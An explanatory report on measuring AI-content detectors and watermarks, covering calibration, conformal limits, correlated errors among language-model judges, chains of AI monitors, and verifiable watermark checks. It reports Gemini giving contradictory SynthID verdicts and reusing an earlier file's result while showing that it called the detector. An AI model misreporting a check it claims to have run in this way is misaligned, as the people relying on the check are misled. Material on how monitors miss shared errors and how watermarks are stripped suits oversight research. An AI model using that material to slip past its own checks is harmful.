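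For example, suppose a tester runs the university's detector on 1,000 machine texts and 1,000 human ones:

| Score | Machine texts | Human texts | Likelihood ratio | Probability of machine writing at a 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 30 | 6 | 5 | 36% |
| Above 60% | 920 | 4 | 230 | 96% |
| All flags | 950 | 10 | 95 | 91% |

A text that scores 55% is then probably human, even though the detector flags it. The first two ratios are rough because only ten human texts scored above the threshold, so a real test would need many more.

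### Measuring and repairing calibration

Some detectors already express their scores as probabilities. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) points out that moderators and journalists treat these probabilities as degrees of trust, while most research on deepfake detectors reports only accuracy. But a detector can separate real items from fakes very well and still be overconfident.

To measure calibration, a tester groups items of known origin by score and counts how many in each group are fake. If 200 items score near 90% and only 140 of them are fake, those scores should have been near 70%.

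A common repair is Platt scaling, which replaces each score s with

adjusted score = 1 / (1 + e^(as + b))

The tester chooses the numbers a and b that make the adjusted scores best fit the labelled items. The adjustment normally keeps the items in the same order, so it doesn't make the detector better at telling them apart.

The adjusted score also reflects the base rate in the tester's sample, so even a perfectly calibrated score can be badly wrong for a population with a different base rate. Suppose half the sample was fake and an item gets a calibrated score of 90%. The odds that it is fake were even before the test and are 9 to 1 after it, so the likelihood ratio is 9. On a website where 10% of items are fake, the odds start at 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 9 makes them even, so the right probability is 50%.

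Forensic scientists test likelihood ratios with a measure called the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr. For fake and real items, it is

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over fakes + average of log₂(1 + LR) over real items]

A perfect system scores 0, and one that always reports a ratio of 1, which is no evidence either way, scores 1. Ratios that strongly favor the wrong answer raise the score the most. The university's detector scores about 0.18 if its users report the correct ratios. If they reported 9,500 for a flag instead of 95, the score would rise to 0.21, even though the detector would flag the same texts.

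Cllr therefore rises both when a method fails to separate the items and when it misstates the strength of the evidence. *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) describes a method for comparing glass fragments with a Cllr of 0.15, and attributes 70% of that to calibration error, meaning ratios of the wrong size, which recalibration might correct. Here too, the test cases should resemble the real one, as *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) advises.

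### What conformal methods guarantee

Sometimes an organisation only needs to limit how often it flags human work. Conformal methods can do this for any detector, even one with poorly calibrated scores. For example, Gowal and colleagues calculate p-values from unmarked pictures.

*Reliably Bounding False Positives* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to text, using a calibration set of human-written texts instead of the pictures. If a new text is also human-written and comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among theirs, so its chance of landing in the top 1% is at most 1%.

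A 1% limit on false positives requires at least 99 calibration texts, and a 0.1% limit at least 999, according to *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026). The limit holds only on average across the calibration sets the tester might have drawn. If the 99 texts happen to have low scores, the threshold will be too low for every later text. With a 1% limit, the chance that the false positive rate exceeds 2% is about 14% with 99 calibration texts, but below 1% with 999. The limit also holds only on average across writers. A detector could meet a 1% limit while wrongly flagging 5.5% of the texts by a tenth of writers and 0.5% of everyone else's.

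Above all, future human texts have to resemble the calibration set. When they don't, *ConformalGuard* (2026) shows that a limit of α on the false positive rate weakens to α + ε, where ε is the total variation distance between the two distributions. With a 1% limit and a distance of 0.05, the rate could reach 6%. The likelihood ratio of a flag would then fall from 95 to 16, and at a base rate of 10%, a flag would be right only 64% of the time.

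The way people collect calibration texts can create this distance. *ConformalGuard* notes that examples someone has confirmed as legitimate are not a random sample. A university that calibrated its detector only on essays nobody had questioned might leave out the unusual human writing that the detector is most likely to flag.

The failures can affect a whole kind of text at once. When Dao and colleagues calibrated SynthID-Text's Bayesian detector on web pages, almost every key exceeded the tolerated rate on about half of their text collections, and almost none did on the rest. According to *Watermarking* (2026), testers who know how the live texts differ from the calibration set can correct for the difference by weighting the calibration texts.

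New language models do not affect this limit, because the calibration set contains only human texts. But new models can lower the detection rate, and so can a stricter limit. On one collection that Zhu and colleagues used, tightening the limit from 20% to 0.5% reduced a detector's detection rate from about 80% to 59%. This test used separate thresholds for texts of different lengths. They had found that longer texts tended to get higher scores, so a single threshold missed short machine texts.

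### Choosing a threshold from the costs

A university that knows a flag is right 91% of the time still has to decide whether that is enough to act on. Jessica (2026), in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, gives a rule based on the costs of the two errors. If P is the probability that the text breaks the rules, acting risks a false accusation with probability 1 − P, and doing nothing risks a missed violation with probability P. Acting has the lower expected cost when

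P > cost of a false accusation / (cost of a false accusation + cost of a missed violation)

If the university considers a false accusation nine times as bad as a missed violation, the probability that a flag is correct has to exceed 90% to justify an accusation. That probability is just above 90% when the base rate of violations is 10%, and far below it when the base rate is 1%.

Deciding whether to reject a flagged paper can be difficult even with an almost perfect detector. Jessica imagines a conference where 40% of authors write their own papers, 40% leave both the thinking and the writing to AI, and 20% have their own ideas but let AI write them up. The organisers want to reject only papers whose ideas came from AI. The detector flags both kinds of AI-written paper, so a flagged paper has a two-thirds chance of deserving rejection. If wrongly rejecting a paper is twice as bad as wrongly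 letting one through, two-thirds is the break-even point. If 25% of authors let AI write up their own ideas and only 35% write for themselves, the chance drops to 62%, which is too low to justify rejection. These shares are guesses, but the example shows that better detection of AI wording would not be enough to decide which papers to reject.

If the detector's likelihood ratios are calibrated, one measurement can serve users with different priorities. A newspaper that is only choosing which pictures to examine more closely can act on a much lower ratio than a court can. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (2013) makes the same point about voice comparison, where the threshold follows directly from how serious each kind of error is.

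### Policy caps

Many institutions cannot quantify the harm from false positives and missed machine texts. Jabarian and Imas suggest that they instead set a policy cap, the highest false positive rate they will accept, and adjust the detector's threshold to stay within it. They can then compare detectors by how many machine texts each one misses under the same cap.

Setting a cap on the share of human texts wrongly flagged as machine-written avoids comparing raw scores, which mean different things in different detectors and genres. In Jabarian and Imas's data, the Pangram threshold that best separated human from machine text was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. Under a cap of 0.01%, Pangram missed about 1% of the texts from most of the language models. GPTZero and Originality.ai did poorly under that cap but much better under a cap of 1%.

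The 1,992 human passages are too few to confirm that a threshold meets the strictest cap. Even if it produces no errors on them, we can conclude only that its error rate on human text is probably below about 0.15%.

A cap limits the share of human texts that the detector flags. Chicago Booth's *How Institutions Can Avoid Making False Claims of AI Use* describes it as the maximum acceptable rate of false accusations, which a university could misread as the share of its accusations that are false. If 1% of texts are machine-written and the detector catches 95% of them, 51% of accusations would be false under a 1% cap. For 90% of accusations to be right under the same conditions, the cap would have to be about 0.1%.

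### Leaving some cases undecided

A detector can also abstain when its confidence is low. Duarte and colleagues tested this with Sem-Detect, their program that compares the ideas in peer reviews and labels each review human-written, AI-polished or AI-generated. When it labelled only the reviews where its confidence was at least 80%, it labelled 79% of them, and 94.7% of those labels were correct. People would judge the other 21%.

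Duarte and colleagues call the confidence scores well calibrated because they averaged 0.91 for correct labels and 0.72 for wrong ones. This gap shows that confidence helps separate right from wrong labels, but an overconfident program could produce the same gap. The published error rates provide better evidence when combined with those averages. Together they imply that Sem-Detect was right about 88% of the time and that its average confidence was about 89%, so confidence closely matched accuracy, at least on average.

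By the same figures, Sem-Detect would decide 790 out of 1,000 reviews, with about 42 mistakes, and leave 210 undecided. Those 210 are harder, and if it had to label them too, it would be right about 61% of the time. If people labeled them instead and also got 61% right, they would add work without improving the overall result. If they got 80% right, overall accuracy would rise from 88% to about 92%.

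Rereading the review for signs of AI style is unlikely to add much, since most people are poor at recognizing machine text. Even a skilled reader may notice only the features the program has already measured. Evidence from outside the text can add more. People can ask the reviewer for notes and earlier drafts, or question them about the paper.

Other evidence, such as a student's drafts, also has a likelihood ratio. Suppose the base rate is 1% and the university's detector flags an essay, making the odds of machine writing 95 to 99, a probability of about 49%. The student then produces a dated series of drafts. If such drafts are 20 times as likely when the student wrote the essay as when a machine did, the odds fall to 95 to 1,980 and the probability to about 5%. Multiplying the ratios like this assumes that the detector's mistakes are unrelated to whether a student keeps drafts.

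Abstention works less well when the confidence scores become unreliable. The 94.7% comes from reviews written by the same language models, with the same prompts, that Sem-Detect had trained on. With unfamiliar models and prompts, it caught 65% of AI-generated reviews, down from 91%. Its "AI-generated" labels were still right 96% of the time, but that figure depends on how many reviews were AI-generated. In the original test, about 31% of reviews were AI-generated, and the labels were right 93% of the time. If 5% had been AI-generated, the same error rates would have made the labels right only about 60% of the time.

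### Estimates for groups

A detector too unreliable to accuse an individual can still give a good estimate for a group. The flagged share contains both correct flags and false positives, and someone who knows the error rates can work back to the true share. Specificity is one minus the false positive rate, here 99%, and

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (detection rate + specificity − 1)

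In the example with a base rate of 1%, the detector flagged 194 of 10,000 texts, or 1.94%. The formula gives (0.0194 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0094 / 0.94 = 1%. The estimate for the group is correct even though about half the flags are wrong. A university could use this estimate to decide whether to replace take-home essays with supervised exams, without accusing anyone. It could also use the estimate as the base rate when judging individual texts from the same group.

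When the true share is small, a slight error in the false positive rate can change the estimate a lot. If the real false positive rate is 0.5% instead of 1%, the same 1.94% flag rate implies a true share of 1.5%. If it is 1.5%, the estimate falls to 0.5%, and if it is 2%, the formula returns a negative number. When 10% of the texts are machine-written, the same half-point errors move the estimate only to 10.5% or 9.5%. Even if both error rates are exactly right, 194 flags in 10,000 texts give a 95% interval for the true share of about 0.7% to 1.3%, because the number of flags varies by chance.

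Often the tester knows only one of the error rates. Isley and colleagues could measure false positives on admissions essays from before ChatGPT but could not estimate the detection rate, because they did not know which later applicants had used AI. In such cases the formula still gives a minimum for the true share if we assume that the detector catches every machine text. In the example, that minimum is 0.95%.

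The formula also assumes that everyone agrees on what to count. Duarte and colleagues ran Sem-Detect on the reviews of about 600 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and compared it with EditLens, a detector from Pangram's maker. Sem-Detect labelled 5% of the reviews AI-generated and EditLens 24%. If 24% of the reviews were AI-generated by Sem-Detect's definition, Sem-Detect could have caught at most about a fifth of them, far below the 65% it caught with unfamiliar models and prompts. The detectors more likely differ in what they count, because EditLens measures how heavily AI has edited a text, not whose ideas it contains. Knowing both detectors' error rates would not show which kind of review the conference should count.

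## Estimating errors when no case has a known answer

Correcting a flag rate for a detector's errors requires detection and false positive rates measured on items of known origin. Sometimes nobody has such items. For example, a company that uses one AI system to look for errors in another's work may have no work that a person has fully checked. It can still run several detectors on the same items and compare their verdicts.

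### What disagreement proves

Suppose two detectors label 100 pictures real or fake and disagree on 30 of them. Exactly one detector is wrong about each of those 30 pictures. They have made at least 30 mistakes between them, so at least one has made 15 or more, and they cannot both be more than 85% accurate. In general,

average accuracy of the two ≤ 100% − (share of items on which they disagree) / 2

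If two detectors disagree on 30 of 100 pictures, the disagreements don't show which detector is worse. One could be perfect and the other 70% accurate, or both could be 85% accurate. If they agree on all 100 pictures, that doesn't show how accurate they are, because both could be right every time or wrong every time.

High agreement can also mean little when one label is much more common than the other. Two programs that each flag a random 1% of items will agree on about 98% of them. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had language models judge the same chatbot answers in six languages. On requests for advice in fields such as finance, Google's Gemma gave matching verdicts 99.9% of the time on whether the chatbot had refused to answer. But agreement corrected for chance was zero, because refusals were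 so rare that the verdict was almost always "no".

### An alarm that needs no answers

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns the argument from disagreement into a general method. The user sets a minimum accuracy that every detector must reach on every label, such as 90% on fakes and 90% on real items. Because the number of fakes is unknown, the program tries every possible number. For each one, it uses the number of items each detector flagged to work out how many correct verdicts that detector could have given. If no number of fakes would let all the detectors meet the requirement, the program raises an alarm.

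With two detectors and two labels, people can do this without a program. A detector that meets the 90% requirement flags at least 90% of fakes and at most 10% of real items. Whatever the mix of fakes and real items, the shares that two such detectors flag of the same items can differ by at most 10 percentage points. If one flags 12% of a newspaper's pictures and the other flags 30%, at least one of them does not meet the requirement.

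Comparing two detectors' verdicts item by item can reveal more than comparing their totals. If each detector flags 50 of 100 pictures but they never flag the same one, their totals match even though they disagree on every picture. Exactly one of them is right about each picture, so their average accuracy is 50%.

The alarm has no false positives as long as every item has one correct label. It works regardless of how the detectors reach their verdicts or whether their errors are related. But it cannot identify which detector has failed, and it does not go off when all of them agree on a wrong answer. Corrada-Emmanuel also warns that the labels may be at fault. For example, Pangram and GPTZero could set off the alarm on AI-polished peer reviews only because they define AI writing differently. A second paper, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel,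 2025), compares the method to a smoke alarm, which cannot show what caused a fire or how to put it out.

### Two tests in two populations

Doctors and vets often have to judge a diagnostic test without a perfect one to compare it with. In 1980 the statisticians Hui and Walter showed how to estimate the error rates of two tests by using both on two populations. The World Organisation for Animal Health recommends such methods for validating tests, according to *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae*.

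Each item in a population is flagged by both tests, only the first, only the second, or neither. The shares of items in these four groups add up to 100%, so three of them determine the fourth, and two populations provide six independent numbers. There are also six unknowns: two detection rates, two false positive rates and two base rates. A single population would provide three numbers for five unknowns.

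Each observed share gives an equation. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* gives the one for items that both tests flag. If b is the base rate, D₁ and D₂ are the detection rates, and F₁ and F₂ are the false positive rates, then

share that both flag = b × D₁ × D₂ + (1 − b) × F₁ × F₂

For example, suppose detectors A and B each catch 90% of machine texts and wrongly flag 1% of human ones. Someone runs both on 10,000 forum posts, 10% of them machine-written, and on 10,000 product reviews, half of them machine-written. The table compares the expected counts if all errors are independent with the expected counts if A and B wrongly flag exactly the same human texts.

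| Texts | False positives | Both flag | Only A flags | Only B flags | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts | Independent | 811 | 179 | 179 | 8,831 |
| Product reviews | Independent | 4,050 | 500 | 500 | 4,950 |
| Forum posts | Shared | 900 | 90 | 90 | 8,920 |
| Product reviews | Shared | 4,100 | 450 | 450 | 5,000 |

If the detectors' errors are independent, solving the six equations gives the correct detection rates, false positive rates and base rates. The equations also have a second solution, in which the labels "human" and "machine" are swapped, so the user also has to assume the detectors do better than chance.

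Each detector wrongly flags 1% of human texts, but when false positives are shared, the equations give both detectors a false positive rate slightly below zero, which a program would report as zero. The estimated base rates rise to 11% and 51% because the method counts the human texts that both detectors flagged as if they were machine texts.

The method therefore depends on the two tests' errors being independent given the truth. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* explains that, under this assumption, once an animal's true status is known, one test's result does not help predict the other's. The assumption often fails when tests work in similar ways. In *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, researchers did not assume independence between two antibody tests that measured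 the same biological process. They added terms for the overlap, but each term is another unknown to estimate.

The base rates in the two populations also have to differ. *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test* describes a plan to treat slaughtered and live animals as two populations. Infection turned out to be about equally common in both, so the study had to combine the groups and rely partly on prior assumptions about the accuracy of one test.

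Finally, each test must have the same error rates in both populations. This is doubtful for text detectors, since Pangram's false positive rate is nearly 60 times higher on recipes than on academic essays.

### More than two detectors

Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 that works with any number of raters. It usually starts by treating the majority verdict on each item as correct and estimating each rater's error rates from those verdicts. It then recalculates the probability of each answer, giving more weight to raters who seem accurate, and uses these probabilities to re-estimate the error rates. It repeats both steps until the results stop changing. Known answers can improve the starting point. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method to combine labels from two language models, starting from 400 items that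 people had labelled.

Three yes-or-no detectors can produce eight combinations of verdicts, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns (three detection rates, three false positive rates and one base rate), so a single population is enough to estimate them if the errors are independent. Four detectors provide 15 numbers for nine unknowns, and the extra six can be used to check whether the model fits. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) warns that passing such a check does not establish that the errors are independent.

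If most raters make the same mistake, the method can treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy and give them more weight. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) argues that language models are especially likely to share mistakes, because developers train them on overlapping data with similar methods. Without the assumption that the models err independently, their unlabelled answers are compatible with a range of error rates. *CARE* (2026) instead tries to model what causes the shared errors, such as a common preference for long answers. This replaces the independence assumption with one about how those causes work.

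### What shared errors cost

Two detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of human texts will both flag 0.01% of them if their errors are independent, and up to 1% if they share their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the cases in between. If p₁ and p₂ are the false positive rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, then

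share that both wrongly flag = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the university whose detector catches 95% of machine texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones buys a second, equally accurate detector. The table shows what a flag from both would mean if 1% of essays were machine-written and the detectors missed machine texts independently of each other.

| Correlation between false positives | Human texts that both flag | Chance that a text both flag is machine-written |
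|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 89% |
| 0.3 | 0.31% | 75% |
| 1 | 1% | 48% |

One flag alone has a 49% probability of being correct, and a second detector with identical false positives adds nothing. When false positives are rare, even a weak correlation between two detectors' errors makes joint false positives much more common. At a false positive rate of 1%, a correlation of 0.1 makes them 11 times as common as they would be if the errors were independent, compared with 1.4 times at a rate of 20%.

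### How often media detectors fail together

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* bases its estimates on two text detectors, whose errors need to be independent. One is the open version of Pangram, a trained classifier. The other is Binoculars, which uses language models' word probabilities and needs no labelled examples. Of 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, both detectors flagged the same 5,278, compared with 5,422 expected if their errors were independent, so their false positives were almost perfectly independent. Their misses were correlated, at 0.27 and 0.18 on two collections of texts that AI had written or helped to write.

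The researchers left out the commercial Pangram 4 because its misses overlapped too much with those of the open version. On one collection, Pangram 4 missed 36% of the machine texts that the open version had missed, but only 4% of those the open version had caught. Yet Pangram 4 flagged none of the 1,593 old pages that the open version had flagged. Two detectors can evidently share misses without sharing false positives, so a tester has to measure the two correlations separately.

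The old pages made the first of these measurements possible because almost none of them could be machine-written. Adding a population like this makes Hui and Walter's approach much safer, because we can measure the false positive rates directly and check whether the false positives overlap. We then need assumptions only about the misses.

In *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, Ali (2026) ran three free detectors on 2,000 images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 2,000 old photographs. At least one detector flagged 20.7% of the photographs, but two or more flagged only 1.7%. The most accurate single detector, which is a fairer comparison, wrongly flagged 5.5%. Requiring two flags cut that by about two-thirds, but lowered the detection rate from 79% to 69%. Ali did not test whether a stricter threshold on one detector would do as well. The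 false positives also overlapped somewhat, since 33 photographs got two flags and independent errors would have produced about 19.

How much detectors' errors overlap can depend on the material. Postiglione and colleagues pooled the scores of their 95 video detectors, giving more weight to the accurate ones. On the standard benchmark, the pooled verdicts were right 86.9% of the time, 26 percentage points above the average detector. On the home videos, pooling added only seven points, bringing accuracy to 60.7%, while pooled human judgments were right 92.8% of the time. A newsroom that measured the benefit of pooling on the benchmark would badly overestimate it for videos from its readers' phones.

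A large majority of detectors can be wrong too. In *WildAIGC-Bench*, 222 of 600 AI-generated images (37%) were each labelled "real" by at least 18 of 24 detector configurations. This overlap doesn't show that the detectors' errors are correlated, because detectors that each miss most fakes will often miss the same ones by chance. But a majority vote among the 24 would still have given an editor the wrong answer on those 222 images.

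Choosing detectors that work differently from each other seems to help. *Fusion Under Component Failure* found that the pair with the least diverse results in its system was two versions of one detector with the same architecture.

### How often language models fail together

Companies increasingly use language models to judge the work of other language models, and some use panels of models, hoping that their errors will cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether they do with nine models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it.

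The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

For k = 9 models, this gives about 2.2 votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

When all nine models gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, the best single model on 71.8%, and Dawid and Skene's method on 70.7%. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

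Some of these errors came from ambiguous sentences that people also disagreed about. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people chose the same answer, the nine models were worth only 2.7 votes. On a different task, choosing the better of two chatbot answers, they were worth 2.0 votes.

Majority voting can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of multiple-choice questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong about a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

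Kohli's panel included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. But better models may not make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that the more accurate ones had more strongly correlated errors.

Using models from different companies does not reliably solve the problem either. The most strongly correlated pair in Kohli's panel was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models with probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to tell whether it treats a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe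 it did not fall at all.

These probes accepted roughly a fifth of false claims, so many of their errors would have overlapped even if the errors had been independent. By the formula, the same drop in correlation would reduce joint errors by a larger proportion for detectors with low error rates. If each detector wrongly flagged 1% of items, the drop would reduce their joint errors by about a quarter.

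### Catching shared errors through contradictions

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing any answers. They asked models about pairs of claims in which exactly one claim had to be true. A pair might be "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they have made the same mistake, and people can tell this without knowing which claim is true.

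Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. If they also both accept the true claim in six of those ten, the contradictions prove that they share an error on at least 6% of the pairs. In the other four, at least one model does not contradict itself, so the shared error goes unnoticed.

On three of the collections in the experiment, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false. Contradictions alone could prove only that at least 2% to 11% were false. A model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one never contradicts itself, so training models to be consistent can hide their shared errors without correcting them. Gorbett and colleagues also tested Dawid and Skene's method on claims about film reviews, and it underestimated how many false claims both models could accept in 51 of 78 pairs.

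### Monitors for the monitors

A company that doesn't trust an AI system may have a second system monitor it. But then it needs a reason to trust the second system, and adding a third would raise the same question. Corrada-Emmanuel calls this the problem of infinite monitoring chains. He argues that the task becomes simpler further along the chain. For example, one model may write a long answer, while the judges only have to choose the better of two answers. The company can then apply a no-knowledge alarm to the judges' choices. But a simple verdict can still be hard to get right. A judge may have to understand all of a thousand-page proof to say whether it contains an error, even though the verdict is a single word.

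Another monitor helps only if it catches problems that the earlier ones missed. Three monitors that each miss 10% of problems will together miss only 0.1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they all miss the same ones. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiment, when the more accurate probe was wrong, the second probe disagreed with it only about 40% of the time.

When two monitors disagree, someone has to find out which is right. Adding a third monitor and taking the majority verdict may give the wrong answer if the third shares the errors of one of the first two. Settling the question takes evidence from outside the chain, such as a few items with known answers or a calculation that people can check.

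## Checking that the detector was run as claimed

A detector's error rates apply to a result only if the detector produced it. Someone who checks a picture through a company's website or chatbot sees the answer but not the test behind it. In 2026, journalists reported three cases in which Google's SynthID check gave contradictory or doubtful answers.

Until Google opened a public website in October, most people could check for the watermark only by asking Gemini, Google's chatbot. Google had also given early testers and journalists a separate dashboard, according to the EBU, an association of public broadcasters. Kohli and Richardson explain that Gemini doesn't just pass on the result of the check, but also uses "its own reasoning" to write its answer.

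### Three answers about one picture

In January the White House posted a picture on X of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, had posted a photograph of the same scene in which Levy Armstrong looked composed. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) describes how reporters tried to find out whether Google's AI had altered the White House picture.

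The Intercept reported that it uploaded the White House picture, a cropped and re-encoded copy of it, and Noem's photograph to Gemini and asked about SynthID. Gemini answered that Google's AI had probably generated or modified all or part of the first two files, and that Noem's version appeared to be the original.

Google then told the reporters that it could not reproduce the answer, so they asked Gemini again. The second answer did not mention SynthID and called the White House picture an authentic photograph in which Levy Armstrong looked "stoic". Less than an hour later, a third answer cited SynthID again, this time as showing that Google's AI had not made the picture.

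Google asked the reporters for the files and the exact wording of their first question. They supplied the files but had not saved the wording. A Google spokesperson said that nobody at the company had been able to reproduce the first answer, and eventually said that she had nothing more to offer.

The second answer was certainly wrong. The White House did not dispute that someone had doctored the picture, and Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was at the scene, said Levy Armstrong had not been crying. The word "stoic" fits Noem's photograph, so Gemini may have confused the two files.

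The conflict between the first and third answers is harder to explain. Another company's AI could have altered the picture, so either answer might be false. A fixed program should give the same result each time it tests the same file, so the error more likely came from the chatbot than from the watermark test. But Google could have changed something between the two runs, and outsiders had no other way to look for the watermark.

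### The right result for the wrong file

In July the fact-checking site Lead Stories found a reproducible fault. Its co-founder, Maarten Schenk, describes the test in *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results In Same Chat* (2026). He had Gemini generate a picture of a confused-looking robot and turn it into a short video. He also made a real photograph and video of a confused-looking fact-checker.

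In each of four chats, Schenk uploaded a file, asked whether it had a SynthID watermark, then uploaded a second file and asked again.

| First file | Gemini's answer | Second file | Gemini's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | No watermark | AI image | No watermark |
| AI image | Watermark | Real photograph | Watermark |
| AI video | Watermark | Real video | Watermark |
| Real video | No watermark | AI video | No watermark |

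All four first answers were right and all four second answers were wrong. Each file got the correct answer when it came first, so the watermark test was working on these files. Gemini was repeating the earlier result, even though a graphic appeared after every question to show that it was contacting the detection tool. Other staff at Lead Stories reproduced the fault with different files. On 16 July Google told Lead Stories that it had released a fix worldwide, and the site's tests appeared to confirm this.

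A tester who opened a new chat for every file would have found no errors, but a fact-checker who checked ten pictures in one chat could have received the first picture's result ten times. Schenk advised people to start a new chat for each item until the fix.

Even a correct answer from Gemini could mislead people, because at the time it recognized only the marks of Google's own tools. It would have found nothing in a ChatGPT picture that carried a SynthID watermark. People had to check those pictures on a separate OpenAI website.

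### Five politicians' pictures

The October case, Full Fact's investigation of five politicians' images, is harder to diagnose. Google's tool had labelled the disputed images "made or edited" with AI.

The watermark test may have produced false positives. But "made or edited" would also be true of a real photograph if a press officer had used Google's AI to remove a passer-by from the background. The politician might not know about the edit, or might not think of it as AI. Google updated the detector after the investigation, which suggests that Google had found something to correct. That could have been the test or the way the tool described its results.

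The original camera files would help separate these explanations. If the detector flags the posted picture but not the original, someone probably edited the picture with AI before posting it. If it flags both, either the detector is wrong or the camera's own software used AI.

### Why the company runs the test

Google could let everyone run the test themselves by publishing the secret key, but this would also help people forge or remove the watermark. With the key to a green list watermark, for example, anyone could see which words are green. They could fill a letter with green words to make it look as if the company's AI had written it, or replace the green words in real AI text to remove the mark.

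A company that keeps the key to itself can control the detector's result. *VOW* points out that people may ask about content the company would prefer not to acknowledge. The company could disown a marked text by secretly testing it with the wrong key, since the text would look unmarked under almost any other key. It could also claim an unmarked text by trying many keys until one gave a strong result. With 1,000 keys, the chance that at least one gives a p-value below 0.1% is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

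The company can rule out both tricks by committing to a key in advance. To do this, it publishes a value calculated from the key. The value does not reveal the key, and in practice it matches no other key. Two of the three proposals below start with this kind of commitment. All three are for text only, so they would not have helped with the pictures above.

### Proving the count

In *PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025), the company runs the test and attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, the proof might show that 128 of a text's 200 scored words are green under the committed key. Anyone can then calculate the watermark score from those two numbers.

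To produce the proof, the company writes the test as a long list of equations. For each word, some equations calculate a number from the key, the preceding words and the word itself. Others check whether that number is low enough for the word to count as green, and the last ones add up the green words. The proof shows that the company knows a key that satisfies all the equations. A company that miscounted or used a different key would have almost no chance of producing a valid proof.

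For a text of 2,000 tokens, preparing the proof took about 30 seconds for the green list watermark and 175 seconds for SynthID-Text. Checking a proof took at most two seconds. These times would be acceptable in a court case or a misconduct hearing, but long for a free service handling millions of requests.

The company would also have to change how it marks text, because the random number generators in existing watermarks make such proofs very slow. Duan and colleagues replace them with a function that suits the proofs, so their method would not work on text already marked with today's SynthID-Text.

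Users still have to show the company their text and trust that it committed to the key it uses to mark texts. A company that marked its texts with one key and committed to another could produce valid proofs that its own texts are unmarked. Outsiders can look for this by generating new texts with the company's model and asking the company to check them.

### Hiding the text from the tester

A hospital may want to know whether AI wrote part of an internal report without sending the report to an AI company. With *VOW*, the hospital can get the colours of the words without revealing the words, then count the colours itself.

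The company first publishes a signed record that fixes the key, the way to split text into tokens and the exact statistical test. The user's program converts each token, together with the two before it, into a number h. It then picks a random number r and sends the company hʳ, which looks random to anyone who does not know r. The company raises this to the power of its secret key k and returns hʳᵏ, with a proof that it used the key it committed to. The program removes r:

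(hʳᵏ)^(1/r) = hᵏ

The result determines whether the token is green. The calculation uses a special arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work out k from these numbers. The company learns how many different combinations of tokens the user checked, and perhaps who asked and when, but not what the text contains. The company can refuse to answer, but the user's program would detect a false answer. If the user saves the exchange, a reviewer who has the text can repeat the check later without contacting the company.

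The calculations for a 500-token text took 62 milliseconds, not counting the time to send data over the network. The user and the company exchanged about 13.5 times as much data as the text contained. With a threshold of one in 100,000, the test detected 93.6% of marked texts with 100 tokens and 99.4% of those with 200.

After a language model paraphrased the marked texts, the test caught fewer than 10% of them, even with the threshold relaxed to 1%. None of the other watermarks in the comparison remained reliable either.

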